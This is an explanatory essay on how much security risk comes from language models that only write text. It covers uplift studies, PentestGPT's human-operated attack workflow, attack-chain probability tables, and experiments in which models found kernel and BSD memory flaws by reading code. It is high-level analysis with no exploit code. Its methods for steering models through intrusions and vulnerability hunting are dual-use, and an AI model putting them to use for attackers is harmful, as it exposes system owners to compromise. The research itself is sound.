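# Security risks from language models that can only describe actions

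## What does it mean for a model to only describe actions?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a request. Most people know these programs as chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A chatbot can explain how software works, point out a mistake in code or lay out the steps of a task. Some of this is useful to attackers as well as defenders, because repairing a flaw and breaking in through it require much the same knowledge.

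A language model is text-only when it can return text but cannot run commands, open connections or change files. A person has to carry out whatever it recommends. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands and returns the results to the model. Security researchers disagree about how much danger remains when a model can only write.

### Terms from computer security

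A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The glossary page on *vulnerability* from NIST, the American standards institute, lists more than a dozen definitions. Many of them also include weak procedures and controls, so a factory password that nobody changed counts too. An exploit is the input or program that makes use of a vulnerability, much as a strip of plastic can slide back a faulty door latch. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines it as a tool that misuses a vulnerability. A vulnerability can therefore exist for years without being exploited, and an exploit fails on a system that lacks the flaw it targets.

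An attack chain is the sequence of stages from first survey of a target to the attacker's goal, each of which must succeed. A burglar, for example, has to choose a house, get in, find the jewellery and leave unseen. According to Microsoft, the idea came into computing in 2011, when the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin adapted the military concept of a "kill chain". Because every stage must succeed, an attacker who is likely to get through each one can still be unlikely to complete the chain. Someone with a four-in-five chance at each of five independent stages reaches the end about one time in three.

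Defenders study the same routes when they build a threat model, a structured account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, by what routes, and which routes matter most. To list the routes, many start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of tactics and techniques observed in real attacks. MITRE's *Get Started* guide describes a tactic as the reason for an action and a technique as the way of carrying it out. For a burglar, getting indoors would be a tactic and trying the windows a technique. MITRE also warns that the catalogue documents only observed behaviour, so new techniques will be missing from it.

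A capture-the-flag challenge is a security exercise on a deliberately vulnerable system, which the player solves by recovering a hidden string of characters. The challenges vary widely in difficulty, so a claim that a model "solves capture-the-flag challenges" means little unless the reader knows which ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level contest in 2025 but solved none of the challenges in a professional-level one.

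Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than the same kind of person does without it. If beginners with a cookbook bake a decent loaf three times in ten, and beginners with the cookbook and a chatbot manage five, the uplift is two loaves in ten. The baseline here includes the cookbook. For harmful uses, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) likewise includes the documents, search engines and ordinary software that anyone can already get, because otherwise uplift would include whatever a person could have looked up without the model. Uplift studies often focus on novices, meaning people without offensive security training, though the cutoff varies between studies.

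Organisations do not agree on what the word means either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts several usages. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have used it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The British government's AI safety institute has tied the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the change in performance between one version of a model and the next, without reference to human performance.

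### Four arrangements, one model

Finding out whether a home router runs outdated software is a harmless job. The owner compares the version number on the router with the newest one from the manufacturer. NIST notes that various organisations keep public databases of vulnerabilities by version number, so the owner can also use an old number to look up which flaws the router probably has. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes professionals doing this kind of matching as a routine part of penetration testing, which is breaking into a client's systems to find the weak points before someone else does.

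In the simplest arrangement, the model answers questions. Suppose a router's owner asks how to check whether its software is up to date. The model replies that the version number usually appears on a settings page and that the manufacturer's support site lists the latest release. The owner then finds both numbers and compares them. The model sees none of this, so it can't correct an owner who mistakes the hardware version number for the software one.

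The model can also write code that a person runs. For example, the router's owner might ask for a short program that reads the router's version number and compares it with the latest release. The program does much of the work the owner would otherwise do, and could check fifty routers about as easily as one. But the owner still decides to run it, and the output appears on the owner's screen. If the program stops with an error because this router lays out its settings page differently, the model receives no sign of the error.

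If the owner pastes that error message into the conversation, the model begins to direct a person who reports each result back. Each reply proposes a step, the owner takes it and types what happened, and the next reply depends on that report. The model gets feedback, but only second-hand, at typing speed, and without any details the owner leaves out. PentestGPT, an early tool built on this pattern, was published by security researchers Deng and colleagues in August 2023. It paired a human operator with a language model to break into capture-the-flag machines. As Happe and Cito recount, its designers found that the models had enough knowledge but lost track of earlier findings, so they gave the system a hierarchical to-do list.

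An agent runs its own commands. When the owner asks it to check the router, the model first requests the version number. The scaffolding is the program around the model that passes it information, runs its commands and keeps it working towards a goal. It carries out the request and gives the model the router's reply. The model then requests the manufacturer's list, and the loop continues until the owner gets a plain answer. The model receives every result directly, while the owner sees the intermediate results only by choosing to look. Dealing with an odd settings page takes one more turn of the loop instead of an evening of copying and pasting.

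Strictly speaking, even the agent's model produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer supplies a list of tools and the required format for requests to each. The model returns a structured request that names a tool and provides its inputs. The developer's program runs the operation, or Anthropic's servers do so for certain tools, and the result goes back into the conversation. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Without the list, the same model can still describe sending an email, but no email is sent.

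Answering questions, writing code for someone else to run, and directing a person step by step are therefore all text-only, and the same model can serve in all four arrangements. Whether a model "can only describe actions" depends on how somebody has set it up and has little to do with what it learned in training. Text-only use and direct action have existed side by side from the start. In what Happe and Cito identify as the first paper on language models for penetration testing, from July 2023, Happe and colleagues asked ChatGPT for an attack plan and also built a prototype that attacked a deliberately vulnerable machine by itself.

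Mayoral-Vilches (2025) draws the line in the same place in *Cybersecurity AI*, which adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation into a scale from 0 to 5 for security tools. At Level 2, where he places PentestGPT, the AI suggests strategies and generates code, but a human executes every action. Only at Level 3 does the AI scan and exploit systems itself. Other scales use the terms differently. One scale in the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) calls an AI that contributes only when a human invokes it a "consultant" and reserves "agent" for full autonomy, although the survey notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. An AI is an agent if it runs commands and receives the results in a loop, even if a person watches it and approves each step.

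The line between describing actions and taking them is blurry in practice. The model behind a chat window may not be text-only, since a provider can run web searches or code on its own servers before the reply reaches the user. A chatbot that searches the web does open connections, even if it cannot access the user's router. A person who pastes in every suggested command without reading it does the same job as scaffolding, but more slowly. Happe and Cito expect interactive and autonomous use to converge as people hand over larger and larger tasks.

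### Knowledge, use and harm

Dangerous advice raises three separate questions: whether the model knows something, whether a person can use what it writes, and whether harm becomes more likely as a result. Arguments about such advice tend to treat these as one question, but each requires different evidence, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

An examiner can test a model's knowledge with only the model and an answer key, for example by asking which flaws affect a given router version and comparing the reply with the public record. Refusals, where the model or a filter declines to answer a request, complicate this a little because the model may well have known the answer. In 2025, after reviewing two years of research, Happe and Cito concluded that off-the-shelf models already had enough general background knowledge for penetration testing. They concluded that the models' weakness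 was reliability, because the same system found different things each time it was run against the same target.

Whether a described action is carried out successfully also depends on the reader. A router owner may be unable to open the settings page, miss an incorrect instruction, or lose interest. People can fail even with very capable models. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), half of the 157 participants were given access to AI tools, but nearly everyone failed the harder attack chains with or without them. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models working as agents later solved the same challenges in under an hour each. Because both the model and the setup had changed, we can't determine from this result how much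 each contributed.

Harm is even less certain. The person asking about an old router is most likely its owner. An attacker who asks might have found the same answer with a search engine, or might find that the router was updated last week. Experts who estimated AI's help to attackers for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gave opposing arguments about how much it would help an intruder who is already inside a system and wants higher access rights. One argument was that AI would not help much, because success at this stage depends mostly on how the defender has configured the system. The other was that good guidance would help, because most small and medium-sized firms have configured their systems terribly and left an intruder many weaknesses to exploit.

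A rise in recorded attacks also does not prove that AI is causing more of them, because the rise can come from better detection. Partly for this reason, Bengio and colleagues were uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, although they found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations. A low success rate does not prove that advice is harmless. If a chatbot barely improves each person's chances but persuades ten times as many people to try, the number of successful attacks can still go up.

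### Why text-only use still matters

Models that only describe actions are still worth studying now that agents are common, partly because people still use chatbots. In mid-2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reported that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people on individual plans sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. These figures include conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web or ran code, so text-only use could be much lower than the totals suggest.

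Many deployments also leave tools out, often for practical reasons. A developer has to enable each tool, and Anthropic advises against using tools when the model can answer from its training or when a user asks a single question that doesn't require running anything, because every call adds delay.

Safety testing is the other area where models are still used only to produce text. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* cites promises by OpenAI to track "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to inexperienced makers of biological threats, and by Google to track assistance with high-impact cyberattacks. But the paper found few experiments that measure such help, and faulted the existing ones for small samples and missing control groups. Benchmarks are much cheaper to run. They score a model's outputs on a fixed set of test items, and in many of them the output is a written answer that nobody tries to carry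 out.

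## Why might written advice be enough for an attack, and why might it not?

A person who follows a model's advice and reports the result can get a correction, so the model doesn't have to be right the first time. A bad instruction may waste ten minutes without ruining the whole attempt. But this depends on accurate reports, and people often describe results inaccurately.

Suppose a printer no longer appears on someone's home network. The model suggests checking that the printer is connected. The owner sees that the power cable is plugged in and types "yes, it's connected". The model then assumes the network connection works and proposes an hour of work on the laptop, which would be good advice for a different fault. An attacker relying on a chat model can run into the same kind of misunderstanding while working on someone else's system, which they may never have seen before.

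### PentestGPT and its human operator

PentestGPT, a 2023 tool that paired a human operator with a language model, grew out of an experiment in which people carried out chatbots' instructions by hand. In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether three chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard) could guide people through breaking into 13 practice machines. They divided the standard solutions into 182 sub-tasks so that they could credit partial progress. Certified penetration testers did what the chatbot recommended and reported the results without comment. They had to follow instructions even when they could see a mistake, because the experiment was meant to measure the model's ability, not theirs. GPT-4 got into four of the seven easy machines, one of the four medium ones and neither of the two hard ones. It completed just over half of the sub-tasks.

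The most common cause of failure was losing track of earlier results, which the researchers recorded 74 times. False commands were second, with 55 cases. In these, the model typically chose a suitable tool but got the settings wrong, or named a tool that did not exist. The models also focused on their latest findings and neglected older leads. They recommended password guessing 235 times where the standard solution did not require it.

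PentestGPT addresses these failures by dividing the work among three separate conversations with the model. The first keeps the plan, a tree of tasks with the status of each, and picks the next task. The second receives only that task and turns it into detailed instructions. The third condenses the long output of security tools and web pages so that it fits into the plan. After every update, the program checks that only the lowest-level tasks have changed, which prevents an invented detail from altering the higher-level tasks. The operator carries out the instructions, feeds back the results, and can question or amend the plan. Using GPT-4, the system solved six of the seven easy machines and two of the four medium ones. It still struggled with the hard ones, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the design organising the model's knowledge without adding to it.

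Researchers disagree about how much the human operator contributes. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) describes the model as supplying the expertise while the human carries out the steps and supplies judgement, a reversal of the usual roles. It concludes that PentestGPT opened penetration testing to people with limited background. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) is more cautious. It gives the example of a user who worked out unaided that a firewall was making a tool fail, and finds it unclear how far such interventions explain PentestGPT's success. Even in the strict trials with the three chatbots, testers used some judgement of their own. They adjusted commands that suited an older version of a tool, and they relied on their own expertise to operate graphical programs. The results are therefore good evidence that an expert following a model's text could break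 into the easier practice machines in 2023, but weak evidence about what a beginner would do with the same text.

### What advice can add

Written advice may be enough for an attacker who mainly lacks knowledge. Happe and Cito argue that penetration testing relies heavily on pattern-matching, because companies buy the same products and misconfigure them in the same ways. They cite industry studies finding that over 90% of the thousand largest companies use the same Microsoft system as their main way of checking who may log in. A model trained on many accounts of past break-ins can describe these patterns to someone who has never seen such a network. But patterns mislead on unusual targets. Hard practice machines often contain services that look vulnerable but aren't, and none of the three chatbots got into a hard machine.

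Advice can also help an attacker decide what to try first. A survey of a company's systems may turn up dozens of possible weaknesses, and an attacker with only a weekend gains a lot from knowing where to start. The 2023 chatbots were bad at making this choice, as their reliance on password guessing suggests, and PentestGPT had the same problem even with its plan. But the failures of those models are a poor guide to how models three years newer would perform.

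An attacker who can't program doesn't have to learn if a language model supplies a finished program to run. But if the program doesn't work, or does something other than what the attacker wanted, they may not be able to tell because they can't read the code.

The ability to diagnose errors is probably the largest advantage a chatbot has over a library. A reader can paste in an error message and the chatbot can suggest what to change, which a networking textbook can't do. But some failures produce no error message. A network scan that misses the important machine, for example, finishes normally, so the reader has no sign of a problem to ask about.

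### The public-information objection

The sceptic replies that much of this help is already public. Models learned about attacks largely from manuals, blog posts and courses that anyone can read. Happe and Cito describe a 2024 study in which models could solve capture-the-flag challenges if blog posts and walk-throughs covered similar tasks well. This suggests that an attacker with a search engine and some time could often have found the same material.

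Real attacks also seem to need little secret knowledge. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* summarises the review that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2026, and reports that most successful attacks still rely on known vulnerabilities, weak credentials and social engineering (tricking people). According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the same review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began by one of four familiar routes: public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and remote services.

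Written advice can help an attacker by narrowing the choice of methods, even if those methods are already public. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One type is the attention hazard, where pointing to a potent idea raises the risk even though the idea is already public. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary "faces a vast search task" in finding the one most likely to work.

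On this view, selecting and adapting public information is skilled work that few people can do. Tax law is public, but people still pay accountants to tell them which parts apply to them. Happe and Cito cite an estimate that the world is short of 4.7 million security professionals. That shortage would be odd if reading were enough to do the work, though the figure covers all kinds of security work, not just breaking into systems. A chatbot that takes a description of an unusual system and picks out the few relevant facts from thousands has done part of a professional's job.

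Bostrom considers only true information, but a chatbot's advice mixes true and false, and a false lead makes the search longer. He also leaves open how common or serious such hazards are, so his argument shows that public information can add risk but gives little indication of how much. The added risk depends on how much better the model selects information than a search engine, which also ranks its results. For a famous flaw in a popular product, the difference may be close to nothing. It should be larger when the attacker has to combine several facts about an unusual system for which nobody has written a walk-through. The 2024 result gives the least reason to expect a model to succeed in such cases, so the public-information objection loses force as models get better at problems without a published solution.

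The NCSC worries about public weaknesses for a different reason, which is that so many remain unfixed. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports the agency's judgement that attackers will likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, made the same point in a November speech covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. He said that AI had not created new ways to attack, but that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws "at a scale that was once unimaginable". This is a strong reason not to take comfort in the age of the methods, but it is a weaker argument about text-only models, because scale of that kind comes mostly from automation, and a person copying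 commands out of a chat window can't match it.

### What remains the attacker's problem

Even with good advice, an attacker still needs a way into the target, machines to work from and the patience to finish. According to BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with the British intelligence agency GCHQ, AI lets more people attempt attacks, "but human capability still matters", and attackers can move "faster, not necessarily smarter".

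The argument that written advice is not enough is weakest when an attacker is trying to gain access to an organisation. A common way in is phishing, a message that deceives an employee into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. The text is most of what a phishing attack needs, although someone still has to send it to the right person. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a May 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged that attackers were "almost certainly already using AI" to gain access by social engineering, survey victims and produce basic malware.

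Advice helps less with infrastructure. A chatbot can explain what servers and accounts an operation needs, but the attacker has to obtain them and keep them running. The same assessment predicted that skilled criminals would sell AI-enabled tools as a service. A novice could then buy a working tool instead, but advice would contribute little to the harm.

Following written advice also takes patience. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* identifies PentestGPT's reliance on a human to run the tools as its bottleneck. In the trial by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, nearly everyone failed the harder attack chains with or without AI. Someone who considers written advice dangerous could reply that quick diagnosis helps beginners continue past dead ends where they would otherwise quit, and that the most worrying attackers would persist anyway. Both points are plausible, but the PentestGPT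 experiments can't settle either because the testers were professionals following instructions.

The forecast that human obstacles would limit attacks in general has held up less well. In May 2025 the NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. It published a newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, in November 2026, with projections to 2028, and in December a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Automation avoids the problem of human impatience by removing the need for a person to carry out the steps, but it doesn't make someone following a chatbot's written advice any more patient.

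### Five steps and one reader

An attacker's ability to judge the answers matters more than it may seem. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the attack chain has five independent stages and the advice for each has a four-in-five chance of being right. An attacker who never notices wrong advice completes the chain 33% of the time, as before.

Now suppose the user can ask for one correction at each step that fails, and the correction is also right 80% of the time. If the user notices every failure, a step fails for good only when both answers are wrong, or 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Each step then succeeds 96% of the time, and all five succeed 82% of the time. If the user notices only half of the failures, each step succeeds 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 88% of the time, and all five succeed 53% of the time.

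| Failures the user notices | Each step succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 33% |
| Half | 88% | 53% |
| All | 96% | 82% |

The advice is equally good in every row, so the difference comes entirely from the user's ability to recognise errors. A user who notices no errors would reach 82% only if the model were right 96% of the time at the first attempt. An examiner who scored only the first written answers would give the model 80% in all three cases.

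Some errors, such as a failed login, are easy to recognise without training, but others look like progress. Deng and colleagues recorded 40 failures in which the model misread the output of a scan and 37 in which it misread source code. A beginner cannot interpret the output or the code themselves to check the model's reading.

The independence assumption leaves out a lot, and the omissions don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. If the model misidentifies the target's software early on, its next four answers may all be wrong, and a fresh correction may repeat the mistake. Repeated attempts with PentestGPT showed a similar pattern, with successes and failures clustering by machine. The researchers ran it five times against each of ten machines on a training site, and 17 of the 50 runs succeeded. If every run had had an independent 34% chance of success, only about one machine should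 have resisted all five attempts, but five did. Retrying was useful on the machines PentestGPT was able to compromise and achieved nothing on the others.

Clustered errors can also favour the attacker. If advice is entirely right for 80% of targets and entirely wrong for the rest, each step is still right 80% of the time on average, but the whole chain also succeeds 80% of the time without any corrections. That would suit an attacker who doesn't mind which target is compromised. Uneven difficulty between steps has the opposite effect. If four steps each succeed 95% of the time and a fifth succeeds 20% of the time, the average is still 80%, but an attacker gets through all five only about 16% of the time. The calculation also assumes that every failure allows a second try, although a real system may lock the account or alert its owner. Finally, it assumes there is only one route to the goal,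 but an attacker who gets stuck may be able to look for another.

### Who gains more, novices or experts?

Either novices or experts could gain more from written advice, depending on the assumptions. For a novice who notices half of the failures and had almost no chance alone, advice raises the chance of completing the original chain by about 53 percentage points. An expert who would have completed the same chain 80% of the time without help can gain at most 20 points. When the advice is mostly right and the failures are fairly visible, novices gain more because they have more room to improve.

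If the task is harder and the advice for each step is right only half the time, an expert who notices every failure and gets one correction per step completes the chain 24% of the time. A novice who notices one failure in ten completes it 4% of the time. If neither could have done it alone, the expert gains about six times as much from the advice. Bostrom's distinction between data hazards and idea hazards fits this case. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as a blueprint, whereas an idea hazard lies in a general idea that may be all the guidance a well-prepared person needs. An expert can make use of a hint, but a novice needs correct details.

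In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected AI tools to uplift novice criminals "from a low base", but thought that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. The low base matters when interpreting claims of large gains. Someone whose chance of success rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred is ten times more likely to succeed, but will still nearly always fail. Across a hundred thousand such people, however, the number of successes would rise from a hundred to a thousand.

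Written advice may save an expert time without making an attack on any one target more likely to succeed. Suppose an expert who would have broken in after a week's work now needs two days. The uplift on that target, measured in completed attack chains, is zero, but the expert can now attack three targets in the time one used to take.

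## Can a model find vulnerabilities by reading code alone?

Looking for flaws in source code suits a text-only model better than most security work does, because both the code and the report of its flaws are text. Nobody has to describe a remote machine's behaviour to the model, which removes a common source of misunderstanding. The model can still be wrong, so somebody has to check its findings.

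### What the reader has to work out

Some flaws are visible in one place in the code. For example, a program might copy a message into a space that holds 100 characters without checking the message's length. A reader can understand this error, called a buffer overflow, just by noticing the size of the space and the missing check.

A use-after-free error is harder to see. Programs constantly borrow pieces of memory and give them back ("free" them) so that other data can go there. A program finds each piece by its address, and several parts of the program may hold a copy of the same address. The error occurs when the program uses one of these copies after freeing the memory, which may by then hold other data. Often the program just crashes, but an attacker who can influence what now occupies that memory may be able to do more.

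In a use-after-free error, the line that frees the memory and the line that later uses it are often in different functions (the named blocks that make up a program), and each function can look correct on its own. The reader has to follow the address through every function that receives it and work out, for each route through the code, whether the memory has been freed before it is used. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of known flaws in Linux, contrasts these errors, which require reasoning about how long an object remains valid in different contexts, with overflows, which mainly require keeping track of values and sizes.

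Timing also makes some vulnerabilities hard to find by reading. A server handles many requests at once, and one may delete data just as another is about to use it. The programmer had one order of events in mind, and the reader has to think of a different one that appears nowhere in the code. However, a reader can reason about a coincidence without making it happen, which is an advantage over testing. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a Linux flaw with such a narrow time window that automated testing gave no hint of it until the coincidence occurred.

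### Heelan's experiment

Security researcher Sean Heelan ran the best-known test of reading alone, which he described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025). He had found a use-after-free error by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He then checked whether OpenAI's o3 model would report the same flaw if he gave it the code. He used OpenAI's API with no tools or scaffolding, so each run was one request and one answer.

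The flaw was in the code that handles a client logging in. Heelan supplied that code, the functions it calls down to three levels, and the routines that receive requests and close connections, about 3,300 lines in total. In 100 runs, o3 reported the flaw in 8 and found nothing wrong in 66. Heelan also counted 28 false reports. The post does not explain why these figures add up to 102, but perhaps a couple of answers contained more than one report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

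Heelan next gave o3 the code for every type of request at once, about 12,000 lines. This time o3 found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. But in the output of another run, Heelan came across a flaw he hadn't known about, in the code for logging off. One connection could end a session and free the user's record while a second connection to the same session was still using it. Linux developers have since patched the flaw, now catalogued as CVE-2025-37899. As far as Heelan knew, nobody had publicly described a language model finding a flaw of this kind before.

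The new report also showed him that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate. He had suggested erasing the address right after freeing the memory, but the logoff code already did that and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the memory between the two steps. When he reread o3's reports on the first flaw, he found that o3 had made the same mistake in some and avoided it in others. He might therefore have written a better fix with o3's help, but so many of the reports were false that he doubted he would have read each one closely enough to notice the problem.

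Heelan contributed a good deal to the result. He chose the target, and for the first test he selected enough code to cover a flaw whose location he already knew. He told o3 to look for use-after-free errors, explained the server's architecture and threat model, and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He had not tested whether these instructions helped. He also recognised the one new and correct report among the false ones. The choice of code matters less than it might seem, because he followed a rule that a program could apply to any request handler, and the 12,000-line test relied on much less prior knowledge. Checking the reports is harder to automate, since it takes someone who can read kernel code.

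Even with that help, the result went beyond what Meta's researchers had thought possible ten months earlier. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) judged that language models had little ability to reason about programs, "even at a small scale", that real programs were too large for a model to take in, and that real searches needed feedback from tools, which models could not yet handle. They tested models on toy programs, with one request for each, and noted that Google's Naptime, which gives models tools, had done far better on their earlier benchmark. Heelan's experiment most clearly contradicts the judgement about reasoning. The judgement about size holds up better, since o3 could take in 12,000 lines but found the known flaw much less often at that length.

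### The cost of trying again

Anyone can make up for a low success rate, such as 8%, by repeating the same request. If each run has an independent chance *p* of finding the flaw, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Reaching a 90% chance takes 28 runs at 8% per run and 230 runs at 1%.

Every extra run can also produce false reports. At the rate in Heelan's first test, 28 runs would produce about 8 false reports and 2 correct ones. He put the larger test's signal-to-noise ratio at roughly 1 to 50. If that means 50 false reports for each report of the known flaw, 230 runs would produce about 115 false reports. If he also counted the new flaw as signal, the number of false reports would be closer to 230.

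| Code supplied | Chance per run | Runs for a 90% chance | Correct reports expected | False reports to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 lines | 8% | 28 | About 2 | About 8 |
| 12,000 lines | 1% | 230 | About 2 | 115 to 230 |

If each false report takes an hour to rule out, checking takes a day for the first search and at least three working weeks for the second. The actual time may be shorter, because a model often repeats the same mistake and the checker can then dismiss several reports together.

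The 1% figure is also very uncertain because it comes from a single success. If the true rate were 4%, 57 runs would give a 90% chance of finding the flaw, but at 0.2% it would take about 1,150. Someone looking for unknown flaws knows neither the rate nor whether there is anything to find. Even at 8%, a search of 28 runs misses the flaw one time in ten, so an empty result is weak evidence that the code is safe. More runs may not help either if the model consistently misses the flaw, as Sonnet 3.5 seems to have done.

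Selecting code more carefully can remove much of the checking. In *slice*, a developer known as noperator repeated the search for Heelan's first flaw, but used an ordinary code-scanning program to choose what the model would read. The scan listed 1,722 places where the file server might use memory after freeing it. Limiting the length of the function-call chain reduced these to 217. A small version of GPT-5 read those and kept 9, and the full GPT-5 narrowed the 9 to the correct one. All ten runs found the flaw, at about $3.40 each, and only one produced a second report.

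The models in that experiment only read code, so this is still text-only use. But noperator knew the answer in advance and had written a scan broad enough to include it. GPT-5 was also newer than o3, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the selection.

### Tests of reading in 2026

A model that finds flaws is only useful if it also avoids flagging sound code. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested both abilities on pairs of functions, each made up of a flawed function and its repaired version. A model got credit for a pair only if it flagged the flawed version and cleared the repaired one. It saw one function at a time, had no tools, and answered three times, and the majority answer counted. Tossing a coin for each function would get both right in 25% of pairs. Seven models, including Claude Opus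 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, got both right in 6% to 25% of pairs, depending on the model and the set of pairs.

That comparison makes the models look worse than they are. On the largest set, of 1,000 pairs, Opus 4.8 got both functions right in 17.7% of pairs and both wrong in only 1.9%, whereas random guessing would produce 25% of each. So when Opus gave the two functions different answers, it was right about nine times in ten. It scored low because it gave both functions the same answer in 80% of pairs. GPT-5.2 flagged both functions as vulnerable in 82% of pairs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.67, the same as a program would get by calling every function vulnerable.

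Part of the difficulty comes from the test. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite earlier work which found that many functions in such collections are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, which no reader could discover from the function alone. Heelan avoided this problem by including the surrounding code. But missing information can't explain all of the difficulty. For six smaller models, a simple statistical classifier using the model's internal activity ranked the flawed function above the repaired one in 78% of pairs of similar length, while the models' own answers were at or only slightly above chance. But the classifier's signal followed the code that repairs add, so it may have learned to recognise repairs more than flaws.

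Models have the same trouble with much more famous flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model, and publicised some old vulnerabilities the model had found. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight smaller models the function containing one of these flaws, a buffer overflow in the operating system FreeBSD, with some context and a single request. All eight found it. Only one recovered the full explanation of a 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. That flaw depends on what happens when arithmetic runs past the largest number the computer can store.

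After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then gave both versions to six models, three times each. Every model caught the real flaw every time, but only one found no flaw in the repaired version every time, and three flagged it every time. He concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model, because the system can filter out such errors. His company, AISLE, builds systems of this kind, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The results still support the need for a filter.

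Fort had also told the models where to look. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, another security company, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, eight times per model. None gave a fully correct account of either flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs with the whole file, but identified at least two of its three components in all eight runs with just the function. Heelan's success rate similarly fell when he supplied more code. However, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that Semgrep ran the models through Claude Code, a program that gives them tools, so the models may not have relied on reading alone. AISLE later replied in *System Over Model* that small models could find the FreeBSD flaw without a hand-picked excerpt if a program took them systematically through the whole codebase.

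*RustMizan* (2026) compares reading with tool use more directly. It tested models on 95 flawed code samples based on real vulnerabilities in programs written in Rust. In one setup the model received all the code in a single request, and in the other it could explore the files and compile the program. A model succeeded if it named at least one of the functions at fault.

| Model | Found by reading | Found as an agent | Unusable answers when reading |
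|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 48 of 95 | 44 of 95 | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 of 95 | 44 of 95 | 27% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 37 of 95 | 42 of 95 | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 of 95 | 50 of 95 | 62% |

GPT 5.4 did about as well by reading as it did with tools. Gemini did much worse by reading, but most of its answers broke off partway, and the researchers scored those as failures. Claude lost some answers the same way. The gap between reading and tool use is therefore probably smaller for those two models than the table shows. The scoring is also lenient in both setups, because it doesn't penalize a model for naming sound functions along with the faulty one.

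Other results from 2026 come from systems that run code, so they are weaker evidence about reading alone. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system of agents that found 36 of 40 flaws, and 28 when its designers removed the tools that run the program. On the 12 hardest, the number fell from 9 to 1. *DebugHarness* (2026) describes an agent that repairs flaws. Without its advanced debugging features, its success on one kind of use-after-free error fell from 86.7% to 70.6%, a larger drop than for any other type. Reading seems to work well on easier flaws and much less well on hard ones, at least for these systems. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites a success rate of 84.5% for an agent on CyberGym, but that benchmark asks agents to reproduce known flaws, so the figure is not comparable to the 6% to 25% from the paired tests.

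### From a correct report to a working exploit

A report of a flaw is a hypothesis until someone confirms it, and a text-only model can supply only the hypothesis. The developer who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998 later tried to rediscover the flaw with an AI system, and described the method's rule in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) as "Hypothesize statically, validate by execution". *Revelio* (2026) describes a system that tests its hypotheses by running the program under a tool that detects improper use of memory.

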